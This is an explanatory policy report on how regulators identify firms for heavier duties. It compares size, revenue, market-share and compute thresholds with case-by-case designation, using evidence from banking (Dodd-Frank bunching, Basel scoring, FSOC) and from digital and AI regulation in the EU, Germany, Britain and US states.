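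The law took effect on the day the delay would have ended, so Anthropic never benefited from the delay, but the next company to grow like this will. The harm is limited because every frontier developer has to report critical incidents, whatever its revenue. The delay also applies when revenue falls, so a company whose sales collapse in January keeps its heavier duties until the end of the year.

A company's reported revenue depends partly on accounting choices. If a cloud company sells access to a developer's model for $100 and keeps $20, the developer may record $100 or $80 in revenue, depending on which of them counts as the seller. This could determine whether a company near the threshold crosses it.

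A revenue threshold can exclude a lab for as long as it sells nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The lab had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, and had announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. That money would pay for more than forty training runs at the American threshold of 10^26 operations, using Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million to rent the chips for each run. If the lab has done even one such run, it is a frontier developer under California law, but without revenue it is not a large frontier developer unless it has an affiliate with enough sales.

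MiniMax had about $53 million in revenue in the first nine months of 2025, but it spent more than twice that on research computing in the year to September. It would have had to sell roughly seven times as much to reach California's revenue threshold.

Used alone, a $500 million revenue test would mostly err by covering too many firms, since thousands of retailers, airlines and manufacturers earn that much and train no frontier models. The state laws avoid this by applying a compute test first. The combined test mostly errs by missing frontier developers with less revenue. This gap is temporary for companies that are growing but lasts indefinitely for those that choose not to sell products.

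### Market share and the choice of market

A market-share threshold is meant to measure whether customers could go elsewhere, and its accuracy depends on where officials draw the market. In the cellophane case of 1956, the US Supreme Court put du Pont's share below 20 percent by counting all flexible packaging. It could also have looked at each use separately. Cellophane wrapped less than 7 percent of bakery products, about half of fresh produce and more than three-quarters of cigarettes.

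Chief Justice Warren pointed out in his dissent that du Pont cut the price of plain cellophane by 84 percent between 1924 and 1932, while the price of glassine, a translucent paper that the majority treated as a rival, did not change. If buyers had seen the two as close substitutes, glassine makers should have had to cut their prices too.

An invented example shows how the majority's approach can go wrong. Suppose a roll of cellophane costs $2 to make, and buyers take 100 − 10*P* thousand rolls at a price of *P* dollars. The only producer earns most by charging $6, at which it sells 40,000 rolls and makes a profit of $160,000. If it raises the price by 10 percent, to $6.60, it sells 34,000 rolls and its profit falls to $156,400. Profit falls because the producer has already raised the price as far as it profitably can, but an authority starting from the current price would conclude that other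 materials limit the price of cellophane, and would include them in the market. If the authority started from the competitive price of $2, a 10 percent increase would raise profit from zero to $15,600, and cellophane would count as a market of its own.

The first difficulty with AI developers is choosing what to count. The web traffic firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received about 65 percent of visits to the main AI assistants' websites at the start of 2026. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a large stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 how businesses divided their spending on language models. Epoch has estimated how much computing power the developers used that month. The last row of the table shows each company's share of the total for these three companies only.

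| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to AI assistants' websites | 65% | 21% | 2% |
| Business spending on language models | 27% | 21% | 40% |
| Computing power used by the three | 39% | 35% | 26% |

Under Germany's 40 percent presumption, OpenAI would be dominant by the first measure, Anthropic by the second, and no firm by the third. The first measure also understates Google's share, because web visits leave out the AI answers people read in its ordinary search results.

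API traffic, the requests that other companies' software sends to a model, gives another ranking. If one developer sells 10 trillion tokens at $10 per million and another sells 40 trillion at $1 per million, the first has 71 percent of their combined revenue but 20 percent of their combined traffic. No public figure covers traffic across the whole industry. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, reports that models with downloadable weights handled about a third of its tokens in late 2025. Menlo put such models at 11 percent of business use. OpenRouter's count excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which probably explains part of the gap.

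The shares also change quickly. Menlo estimated that OpenAI received half of business spending in 2023 and Anthropic received 12 percent. OpenAI would have met a 40 percent threshold for designation that year and Anthropic two years later, though neither lead had lasted long enough to suggest that customers were trapped. A share threshold is therefore more likely to include too many firms when it is used to test for market power in a young industry. It would more often miss firms if used to test for systemic importance, as it would have missed CrowdStrike, because a supplier with a tenth of the market can still have customers that many other people depend on.

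### Size in finance

Banking offers a more direct comparison between a simple measure and a richer one, because supervisors have both total assets and the Basel Committee's score for the same firms. Critics of simple thresholds tend to understate the evidence that size works well. *Systemic importance: some simple indicators* (2011), by Mathias Drehmann and Nikola Tarashev of the Bank for International Settlements, compared simple indicators with model-based estimates of how much each large bank contributed to the risk of a system-wide crisis. It found that a bank's size, together with its lending to and borrowing from other banks, was a reliable substitute for those estimates.

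Their benchmark was itself a model, so the result shows only that simple and complicated measures agree, not that either predicts harm. In *The Differential Impact of Bank Size on Systemic Risk* (2018), Amy Lorenc and Jeffery Zhang found that stress at the very largest banks measurably damaged American economic growth, and that the damage increased with the bank's size.

Size is a less reliable guide to systemic importance for banks in the middle of the ranking. In 2017 State Street, which holds securities for other investors, had assets of about $240 billion and was on the list of global systemically important banks. U.S. Bancorp had nearly twice the assets, but its business was mostly ordinary lending and payments, and it was not on the list. An asset threshold low enough to include State Street would also have included U.S. Bancorp, PNC and Capital One. The US Office of Financial Research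 made this argument in *Size Alone Is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks* (2017) and recommended using several indicators.

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, is an older example of a firm whose importance was not clear from its assets alone. At the start of 1998 it had assets of about $130 billion, far less than the biggest American banks, but it also had derivative contracts with a face value of more than $1 trillion, many of them with those same banks. When it nearly collapsed that September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its creditors together, and 14 of them put in $3.6 billion. A score that counted derivatives and debts between financial firms would have placed the fund much higher than a ranking by assets.

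Scoring also introduces its own errors. Sylvain Benoit, Christophe Hurlin and Christophe Pérignon argue in *Pitfalls in Systemic-Risk Scoring* (2019) that the Basel method distorts the ranking, because categories in which banks differ widely have more influence than the equal weights suggest. Suppose banks' scores range from 50 to 150 for size and from 0 to 500 for complexity. Each category counts for a fifth of the total, but size can separate two banks by at most 20 points and complexity by as much as 100. It is hard to tell which ranking is right, because very few large banks have failed since the Basel Committee began scoring them. Some banks that did alarm the authorities, such as Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, were too small to be on the list, so they don't help settle the question.

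A high asset threshold catches nearly all of the most dangerous banks but misses a few specialised ones. Lowering it to catch those also brings in several large, plain lenders for each specialised bank it adds, so over-inclusion soon becomes the more common error. A score reduces both errors if its indicators are well chosen, but it requires collecting a dozen or so figures from every bank. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists indicators but assigns them no weights, so the list cannot produce a ranking to test.

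## Do firms avoid thresholds?

The last section took each firm's figures as given. But once a law imposes duties on firms that meet a threshold, firms near it have a reason to change their figures. A threshold that identified the right firms before the law took effect may therefore identify them less accurately afterwards.

A firm can avoid a threshold by staying smaller than it would like, shrinking temporarily for the measurement date, or disputing what should be counted. To detect firms that stay small deliberately, economists check whether an unusual number sit just below the threshold, a pattern they call bunching. To detect temporary shrinking, they compare firms' size on the reporting date with their size a few weeks earlier or later. Neither sign is conclusive by itself. Managers may like round numbers, and a firm may fall below a threshold because it has become more efficient. The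 evidence is stronger if firms' behaviour changes when a legislature creates or moves a threshold.

### American banks near $10 billion

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, the main US banking reform after the financial crisis, set extra rules for banks with more than $10 billion of assets. It put them under the supervision of a consumer protection agency, capped the fees they could charge shops for debit card payments, and required them to run annual stress tests, which estimate their losses in a severe recession.

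*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, compared banks' quarterly reports from roughly five years before the Dodd-Frank Act with those from five years after it. Among all reports showing assets between $9 billion and $11 billion, the share below $10 billion rose from 48 percent before the Act to 77 percent afterwards. There was no such shift in the neighbouring ranges, from $7 billion to $9 billion and from $11 billion to $13 billion. Banks just under the $10 billion line also crossed it less often. Before the Act, 15 percent of reports showing between $9 billion and $10 billion came from banks that then spent the next four quarters above the line, compared with 7 percent afterwards.

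Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks with at least $1 billion of assets, from 2001 to 2019. The ratio of banks with $10 billion to $11 billion of assets to banks with $9 billion to $10 billion fell from 1.09 before the Act to 0.42 after it. They found no bunching at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rules began, so a preference for round numbers does not explain the result.

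They then used the bunching to estimate the cost of the rules. In their model, a bank must pay depositors more as it grows, so the last billion dollars of assets adds little profit. In the simplest version, a bank that would otherwise hold $*A* billion of assets but stops at $10 billion keeps a fraction (10/*A*) × (1 + ln(*A*/10)) of its profit, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Preferred size ($ billion) | Profit lost by stopping at $10 billion |
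|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0.12% |
| 11 | 0.43% |
| 12 | 1.5% |
| 15 | 6.3% |

Alvero and colleagues estimate that the $10 billion rules cost a bank the equivalent of 0.41 percent of its annual profit. A bank that would otherwise choose to have $10.5 billion in assets should therefore stay below the threshold, while one that would choose $12 billion should cross it. The break-even point is just under $11 billion. Profit changes little near a bank's preferred size, so a bank will give up almost a tenth of its assets to save less than half a percent of its profit. Visible bunching just below a threshold is therefore poor evidence that a law is very burdensome.

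Banks report much higher costs. Alvero and colleagues cite two surveys, which put the cost of the Dodd–Frank rules at 9.9 percent and 1.8 percent of annual profit. Banks that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate, but the bunching estimate of 0.41 percent is hard to reconcile with the cost of the debit fee cap. According to Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve economists estimated that the cap alone cost banks with more than $10 billion in assets about $10 billion a year. That would be 0.41 percent of profit only if those banks earned about $2.4 trillion a year, far more than American banks earn. The cap may mostly hurt banks well above the threshold, in which case the bunching estimate applies only to banks near it.

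### Delay and mergers

Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged higher rates on commercial loans. If so, borrowers paid some of the cost of avoiding the thresholds.

Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, dispute the claim about borrowers. They compared banks near $10 billion with banks further away, before and after the Act. Banks approaching the threshold took in deposits more slowly and cut back on securities, but did not noticeably cut back on loans. They found no relative change in small business lending or in loan rates. They point out that Bouwman and colleagues' evidence on rates comes from syndicated loans, which several banks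 make together and only the largest banks make in quantity. Their own results are somewhat fragile, because when they allowed for fixed differences between individual banks, the estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant.

More importantly, they found that the avoidance was usually temporary. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks slowed their growth near the threshold and then jumped over it, usually by buying another bank. The banks they bought were larger and riskier than typical targets. A bank that has to pay for compliance staff has a reason to spread the cost over more assets.

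*What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, a Kansas City Fed article by Marsh and Jacobs, followed banks for longer. Of the surviving banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in 2010, 61 had passed that threshold by the end of 2024, and four had passed $50 billion. The typical bank of those four grew by 17 percent a year, but by only about 7 percent without its mergers. Banks near $10 billion that did not merge grew more slowly. Marsh and Jacobs did not control for other differences between banks that merge and banks that do not, such as better management, so their results cannot show how many of these mergers the threshold caused.

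The delay kept some banks out of the stricter class for several years, but most eventually entered it. If supervisors mainly worry about size, the mergers are a more serious side effect than the bunching, because a bank that would have grown gradually to $10.5 billion may instead reach $14 billion through a merger. Liberty Street Economics notes that discouraging growth may be useful if very large banks are themselves a danger. That is a reasonable argument for a threshold meant to identify systemically important banks, but not for the $10 billion threshold, since no one considered banks of that size systemically important.

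### What happens when the line moves

The Dodd–Frank Act also imposed tougher rules at $50 billion in assets, where there were far fewer banks to study. In 2016, Liberty Street Economics found no systematic evidence that banks were avoiding this threshold. Alvero and colleagues, using data to mid-2018, found bunching below it, but inferred an extra cost of only 0.11 percent of profit.

From 2020 regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026) examined bank sizes from 2016 to 2023. Under the old threshold, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. This bunching shrank after the change, and banks crossed $50 billion roughly twice as often. New bunching appeared just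 below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion.

This is good evidence of avoidance because the bunching changed when the law changed. But the numbers are small, with five banks crossing $100 billion under the new rules and four having done so before. Deposits also rose sharply during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to regulation.

A much lower threshold produced the same pattern in the 1990s. The Community Reinvestment Act requires banks to serve the areas where they take deposits, including poor ones, and a reform imposed heavier requirements on banks with at least $250 million of assets. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study that found significant bunching below $250 million from 1996 to 2004 and none from 1986 to 1993. The banks that limited their growth to stay below the threshold also rejected more loans in low- and moderate-income areas,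 and other banks did not make up for the lost lending.

Firms responded differently to a threshold in merger law. Until 2001, American companies generally had to notify the antitrust authorities before completing a merger worth more than $15 million. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that still required notice. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors became more common among them. The companies were making deals that the prospect of a review used to discourage, rather than squeezing larger deals under the threshold, so a study that looked only for bunching at $50 million could have missed the effect.

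Wollmann's evidence also concerns merger notification rather than designation, and it comes from thousands of small deals, most of which involved no firm close to dominance. Still, it suggests that officials who raise a threshold should examine how firms behave across the whole range that is newly exempt, since those firms may behave worse once nobody is checking.

### Global banks in December

The Basel Committee's score for global systemically important banks depends largely on year-end balance sheets. A bank can lower some of the measures in the score for a few days at little cost, for example by letting short-term loans to other financial firms expire in late December and renewing them in January.

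Markus Behn and three co-authors, in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that systemically important banks reduced a range of the activities in the score at year-end. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Luis Garcia, Ulf Lewrick and Taja Sečnik, in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (2021), found that banks in the European Union made similar reductions in December, which could be large enough to lower a bank's capital surcharge or keep it off the list.

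Banks may also shrink in December because some taxes and levies depend on year-end figures and because customers do less business over the holidays. Differences between banks are therefore better evidence of threshold avoidance than the dip itself. A year-end tax gives every bank a reason to shrink, but only a bank near a boundary in the Committee's method gains much from a slightly lower score.

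The scoring method also limits how much banks can gain as a group, because each score is a share of the sample's total. If all the banks cut their derivatives by 10 percent on 31 December, no score changes. A bank gains only if it cuts by a larger percentage than the others, and the banks that don't adjust then look more important than they are. Year-end cuts can therefore put banks in the wrong order as well as lower some of their scores.

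In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the year for most of the measures it uses to identify systemically important banks. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of some activity all year but cuts it to $80 billion for the last five days of December. Its year-end figure would be $80 billion, but its daily average would be about $99.7 billion.

| How often the bank measures | Figure used in the score ($ billion) |
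|---|---|
| Once, on 31 December | 80 |
| At the end of each quarter | 95 |
| At the end of each month | 98.3 |
| Every day | 99.7 |

If quarterly figures are averaged, a bank that makes the cut once a year still gets a quarter of the benefit, and it could get the full benefit by making the same cut every quarter. Daily averages would leave it almost nothing to gain, but some of the measures, such as the value of hard-to-price assets, are expensive to calculate every day.

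### Disputed user counts

Online services can stay below a threshold more easily, because they produce the figures themselves and can argue about who counts as a user. The messaging service Telegram reported about 41 million monthly users in the EU in early 2024, a little below the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. Later that year it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. The European Commission began checking whether the figure was right.

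A figure just under the threshold is a reason to check, but it does not prove that Telegram manipulated anything. As with WhatsApp, private messaging does not count, so Telegram could properly exclude people who used it only for that. An outsider who knew how many Europeans had the app would still not know how many read its public channels.

The German fashion retailer Zalando made a similar argument and lost. It sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only hosting those sellers makes it an online platform under the Act. More than 83 million people a month used the site, but Zalando estimated that only about 31 million of them counted, based on the share of its sales that came from other sellers. In September 2025 the EU General Court upheld its designation. The court ruled that the Commission could count all 83 million because Zalando could not show which of them had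 seen other sellers' offers.

Sales are a doubtful measure of exposure, since a visitor can look at ten offers from other sellers and then buy a shirt from Zalando. But the ruling matters more for how it treats missing evidence. If a company's estimate stood whenever nobody could disprove it, companies would benefit from keeping poor records. After Zalando, a company that wants to exclude some users from its count must be able to identify them.

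### What a compute count can leave out

Thresholds based on training compute raise a similar problem. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count all the compute they use to develop a model, because a narrower definition would encourage them to move work into whatever it leaves out. Such a definition might omit work done before training, such as using one model to write or filter data for another. It might also omit the compute used to train versions of a model that are never released, as when a developer trains several and keeps the best.

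Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for a model's first training run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It uses another 1.5 × 10^25 to generate training data, 4 × 10^25 to train a "teacher" model whose outputs the final model learns from, and 3 × 10^25 on versions it discards.

| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| First run only | 6 × 10^25 | No |
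| First run and reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus generating data | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus the teacher and discarded versions | 1.65 × 10^26 | Yes |

California's definition clearly includes the first two items. The developer could argue that it includes only those, because the statute refers to the original training run and later modifications of the model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so this model exceeds it by any of these methods, but the same argument could arise over a smaller model.

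The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published guidelines in 2024 that would not count discarded versions. Casper and colleagues say this would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. They concede that their own broader rule is unclear in some cases, because a developer's research rarely serves only one model. If three models benefit from the same experiments, adding those experiments in full to each model's total would count them three times, and dividing them among the models would let the developer choose which model is assigned the largest share.

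Casper and colleagues would allow two exclusions from the compute count. A developer could leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data, so that the count gives it no reason to skip such work. It could also leave out the compute behind published models and data that it obtained free of charge, because it often cannot find out how much compute they took. The second exclusion would let a developer publish a half-trained model, download it again and continue training with the count at zero. To close this loophole, they suggest counting anything the same developer published recently, for example in the six months before the project began. They would also treat companies that formally collaborate on a model as one developer, so that partners could not split the work between them.

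Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out the original figure and the model is in the systemic-risk class, it instead uses a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold for that class, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

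A fixed fraction is easy to apply, and it exempts the thousands of companies that make small adjustments to a model for their own use. But later stages of training can greatly improve a model with much less than a third of the original training compute. A company could add a full round of reasoning training to a downloaded model and stay well below the threshold. The original developer would still have duties for the model it released, but it may know nothing about the improved version.

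### Predicted avoidance in AI

These AI examples show what the wording of legal thresholds might permit, but none is a documented case of a developer avoiding one. Casper and colleagues' main real example is DeepSeek's V3, which the company said had cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure made V3 look remarkably cheap because it omitted the cost of another DeepSeek model that had helped to train it. They do not claim that DeepSeek was trying to escape a law.

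A model falling below a threshold is also weak evidence that its developer meant to avoid it. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 fell below the American threshold, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, the month before California enacted its law, and the shift to reasoning training is a much more plausible explanation than avoidance.

Researchers would struggle to detect bunching among AI models even if it happened. The banking studies had thousands of observations and audited balance sheets, but only a few developers train models near 10^26 operations. Where those developers publish little, outsiders' estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about two, so a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations could easily be estimated at 4 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. Regulators are not much better placed, because they cannot verify the totals that developers report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI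 Compute*, they also have no independent technical way to detect a training run that is undisclosed or spread across reporting boundaries.

The incentive to stay below the threshold probably varies a lot between developers. Suppose a company cut a planned training run from 1.5 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26. Based on the relationship between compute and test scores that Mertens and colleagues measured, a model that would have answered 70 percent of questions correctly would instead answer about 67 or 68 percent. A start-up might accept that to avoid becoming a frontier developer. A company that has already trained a frontier model would mainly avoid publishing one more report, and would have a slightly worse product to sell against its rivals. As with the banks in Alvero and colleagues' model, the developers most likely to stay below the threshold are those that would otherwise have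 only just crossed it.

Dips on a reporting date are less of a worry in AI than in banking. Training compute and annual revenue accumulate over time, so a developer cannot reduce them for one day in December and restore them in January. It could postpone a sale from December to January, but that would raise the next year's total.

### How well the remedies work

Counting all the companies in a group together removes the simplest form of avoidance. American bank holding companies cannot escape the $10 billion rules by dividing one bank into two, because the threshold applies to consolidated assets, as Ballew and colleagues note. Bunching at $10 billion occurred anyway, because counting affiliates together does not stop a group from keeping its total assets below the threshold. The method also requires an accurate list of affiliates, which South Korea's regulator has had trouble getting, and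 a definition that avoids gaps such as the one in the FRONTIER Act.

Averaging a firm's size over time should stop it from avoiding a threshold through a temporary dip, but should do little if the firm really restrains its growth. The American rules are consistent with that. Alvero and colleagues explain that the stress test requirement depends on a bank's average assets over four quarters, and the consumer agency's supervision on its lowest assets in the last four quarters. Only the debit fee cap depends on a single date, the end of the calendar year. Banks bunched below $10 billion anyway, because they were holding back growth and not just reducing their reported assets for one day. Exit rules can have an effect similar to averaging. Under the Digital Services Act, a service has to stay below 45 million users for a whole year before the Commission removes it from the list.

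Legislators can also spread requirements over several thresholds, so that each step is smaller. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* warns that a single yes-or-no test can create "cliff" effects, and the Cleveland Fed found weaker bunching at $250 billion, where fewer entirely new requirements begin, than at $100 billion. But smaller steps do not clearly reduce avoidance overall. In Alvero and colleagues' model, the range of banks that stay below a threshold to avoid its requirements grows with the square root of the cost of crossing it. A single threshold that costs 0.4 percent of profit holds back banks whose preferred size is up to about 9 percent above it. Four thresholds that cost 0.1 percent each hold back banks up to about 4.5 percent above each one. If banks are spread evenly across sizes, the four thresholds hold back about twice as many banks, each by about half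 as much.

Anti-circumvention clauses let officials ignore arrangements made to get below a threshold. American merger rules have one, and in 1996 the food and consumer goods company Sara Lee paid $3.1 million to settle allegations that it had improperly avoided notifying regulators of its purchase of a shoe-polish business. The Digital Markets Act forbids companies to split up their services to stay below its thresholds. These clauses work against legal arrangements, where documents may reveal the motive, but they are of little use against a bank that grows slowly or a developer that chooses a smaller training run, because either can give a respectable business reason.

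For AI, Casper and colleagues propose itemised accounts that an auditor can check, and separate thresholds for compute and cost, with the law covering any model that exceeds either one. A developer that buys data written by people uses less compute but spends more money, and one that generates data by machine does the reverse. A law that covers only models above both thresholds is easier to avoid, because a developer needs to stay under only one. New York's original law required both. In 2026 the state dropped the cost test, so developers can no longer avoid the law by keeping costs down, but it did not add the separate cost threshold that Casper and colleagues recommend.

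A residual power to designate firms below the threshold is the only one of these remedies that works when a firm has genuinely limited its size, because officials do not have to prove evasion. The European Commission used such a power for iPadOS and has a similar one for AI models. Firms gain less by stopping at 44 million users or 9.9 × 10^24 operations when the Commission can still designate them, although it has to investigate each case. California, New York and Illinois gave their officials no equivalent power, so a developer whose largest model used 9.9 × 10^25 operations is outside all three laws, whatever its reason for stopping there.

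## Is case-by-case designation too slow, too easily overturned or too political?

A power to designate firms below a threshold discourages avoidance only if officials can use it in time and the designation survives. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has the weakest record. It has designated four nonbank financial companies, and none of them is still designated.

### The Council's four companies

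Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010, two years after the US government rescued the insurer AIG. AIG had guaranteed mortgage securities, which exposed banks in several countries to its losses. The Council has ten voting members, most of them heads of regulatory agencies. A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of them, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the Council.

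In 2012 FSOC adopted a review with three stages. The first was a numerical screen. A company went on to the second stage only if it had at least $50 billion of assets and met at least one of five other tests:

- $30 billion of credit default swaps on its debt (contracts that pay out if the company defaults)
- $3.5 billion of derivative liabilities
- $20 billion of debt
- assets at least 15 times its equity
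- debt due within a year equal to at least 10 percent of its assets.

FSOC expected fewer than 50 companies to pass the first-stage screen. Passing only opened an inquiry, as meeting Britain's one-third test for monopolies did. In the second stage, FSOC staff studied public information and data from other regulators. In the third, they asked the company for evidence, and the Council could then vote to propose a designation, hold a hearing and vote again.

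FSOC designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It added the insurers Prudential Financial that September and MetLife in December 2014. Roy Woodall, who held the voting seat reserved for an insurance expert, voted against designating Prudential and MetLife. Designation exposed each company to capital rules that the Federal Reserve had not yet written.

Only MetLife sued, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. To win, it had to show that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that usually favours the agency. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Collyer (2016) agreed with FSOC that MetLife was eligible for designation but rescinded the designation on two grounds.

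One was that FSOC had not followed its own guidance. In 2012 it had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but with MetLife it assumed distress and asked what would follow. It had also defined a threat to financial stability as one severe enough to do significant damage to the broader economy, but it listed the institutions that had dealings with MetLife without estimating what they would lose or whether those losses would make any of them fail.

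The other ground was that FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. In the law firm Dechert's summary of the reasoning, FSOC could not know whether designation would do more harm than good without knowing the cost.

FSOC could have corrected the first fault by following its guidance or changing it openly. The second is harder to correct, because the benefit of designation depends on the probability of a very rare event. Suppose MetLife's collapse would cost the economy $500 billion, designation would halve the chance of collapse, and compliance costs $500 million a year. If the annual chance of collapse is *p*, designation saves an expected 0.5 × *p* × $500 billion a year, which exceeds the cost only if *p* is above 0.2 percent. Too few large insurers have failed for anyone to tell whether *p* is 0.3 percent, which would justify designation, or 0.1 percent, which would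 not. The Basel Committee avoids this problem for banks by leaving the likelihood of failure out of its score.

The government appealed, but the appeals court had not ruled on the designation when the two sides settled in January 2018, a year after President Trump took office. FSOC had already released AIG in September 2017, by six votes to three, and it released Prudential in October 2018.

### Whether the threat worked

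FSOC released GE Capital from designation in June 2016, before the change of government, and the Council's defenders consider this its main success. GE Capital had cut its assets from about $549 billion at the end of 2012 to about $265 billion, and had greatly reduced its short-term borrowing, which lenders can refuse to renew in a panic. It is better for a company to earn its release this way than to remain designated for decades.

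Case-by-case judgement rewarded this change better than a threshold would have. GE Capital still had more than five times the $50 billion in assets used in FSOC's screen. If that figure alone had decided whether it was designated, GE Capital would have had to shed another four-fifths of its assets to escape designation, and borrowing more safely would not have helped.

It is less clear how much of the change designation caused. General Electric announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of GE Capital and seek release from designation, but it also wanted to concentrate on its industrial businesses, which investors valued more highly. MetLife gave regulation as a reason when it announced in January 2016 that it would separate much of its American retail business. Prudential's assets, however, grew from about $709 billion at the end of 2012 to about $832 billion at the end of 2017, and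 FSOC still released the company after reconsidering how much damage its failure would do.

The threat of designation also weakens if companies stop believing it. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the Council has not designated a firm for more than a decade.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council has changed its approach repeatedly. In 2019, under Trump, it dropped the numerical screen and promised that before designating any firm it would try to deal with risky activities across the whole industry, weigh the costs, and consider the likelihood of distress. In 2023, under Biden, it withdrew all three commitments. In March 2026, under Trump again, it proposed to restore most of the 2019 approach. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*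 reports that the vote was unanimous. The 2023 vote, by different members, was also unanimous.

The 2026 proposal contains one new idea, an "off-ramp" that builds on the experience with GE Capital. FSOC would tell a company or its regulators what to change and give them time to do it before designating the company (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). This could achieve the benefit of designation with less burden, but a company that expects FSOC never to vote has little reason to make the changes. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation.

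### Germany's section 19a

Germany gave its Federal Cartel Office a similar amount of discretion in January 2021, and its designations have lasted. Under section 19a of the competition act, the Office may declare that a company is of "paramount significance for competition across markets". The company must be active to a significant extent on markets where platforms or networks operate. The Office then considers five factors in particular:

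- dominance in one or more markets
- financial strength or access to other resources
- vertical integration and activity in related markets
- access to data that matters for competition
- how far other businesses depend on the company to reach customers and suppliers.

The law has no numerical threshold and does not say how many of the factors a company must meet.

The Office designated Google's parent, Alphabet, in December 2021, Meta and Amazon in 2022, Apple in 2023 and Microsoft in 2024. According to the International Bar Association's *Digital platform regulation*, only Amazon and Apple challenged their designations. Parliament had sent such cases straight to the Federal Court of Justice, skipping the regional court that hears other competition appeals. The court upheld Amazon's designation in April 2024 and Apple's in March 2025. It held that a company's strategic and competitive resources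 could justify designation by themselves, so the Office did not have to show that Amazon had harmed competition or was about to.

A German designation also restricts the company less, because it prohibits nothing until the Office makes a second decision about particular conduct. At that stage, as Competition Policy International explains, the company itself has to justify certain kinds of conduct. The second stage has had some effect. In December 2022, for example, Google abandoned plans to build its News Showcase into its general search results. Stöhr (2024), in *Section 19a GWB as a measure of counter-power*, calls the early results promising but sees a possible weakness in the lack of sanctions when a company offers no commitments. Some companies may have accepted designation because they expected to contest the later decisions instead.

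### Britain's strategic market status

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024 combines judgement with a turnover floor and a deadline. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company only if its turnover exceeds £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide. The company must also have substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, and a position of strategic significance, for instance because many other businesses rely on the activity. The CMA must look at least five years ahead when it assesses market power. It has nine months to decide, and can take up to three months more if there are special reasons.

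The CMA opened an investigation into Google's search business on 14 January 2025 and designated it on 10 October. It opened investigations into Apple's and Google's mobile platforms on 23 January and designated both on 22 October. The mobile decisions cover operating systems, app stores and browsers.

AI made the five-year forecast harder in the search case because the CMA had to consider whether people would start asking AI assistants instead. It concluded that Google, which handled more than 90 percent of British searches, would probably keep its market power. Because a designation applies to a defined activity, the CMA could include Google's AI answers and leave the Gemini assistant for later, so uncertainty over Gemini did not delay the decision about search. If Gemini takes over much of what people now do with search, the CMA will probably need another investigation to add it.

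The British government also put some political pressure on the CMA. A week after the search investigation opened, ministers replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business, and asked regulators to do more for economic growth. The CMA still made all three designations on time. But designation mainly obliges a company to report certain acquisitions, and the CMA has to consult on each further requirement, so ministers can still press for lighter requirements at that stage.

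### Why some designations lasted

The table compares how long each authority took. FSOC does not announce when it opens a review, so the American figures leave out the earlier stages and start in the month each of the three insurers learned it had reached the third stage.

| Company and authority | Months from opening to decision | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| AIG, FSOC | 9 | No challenge |
| Prudential, FSOC | 11 | No challenge |
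| MetLife, FSOC | 17 | Overturned, 2016 |
| Alphabet, Germany | 7 | No challenge |
| Meta, Germany | 15 | No challenge |
| Amazon, Germany | 14 | Upheld, 2024 |
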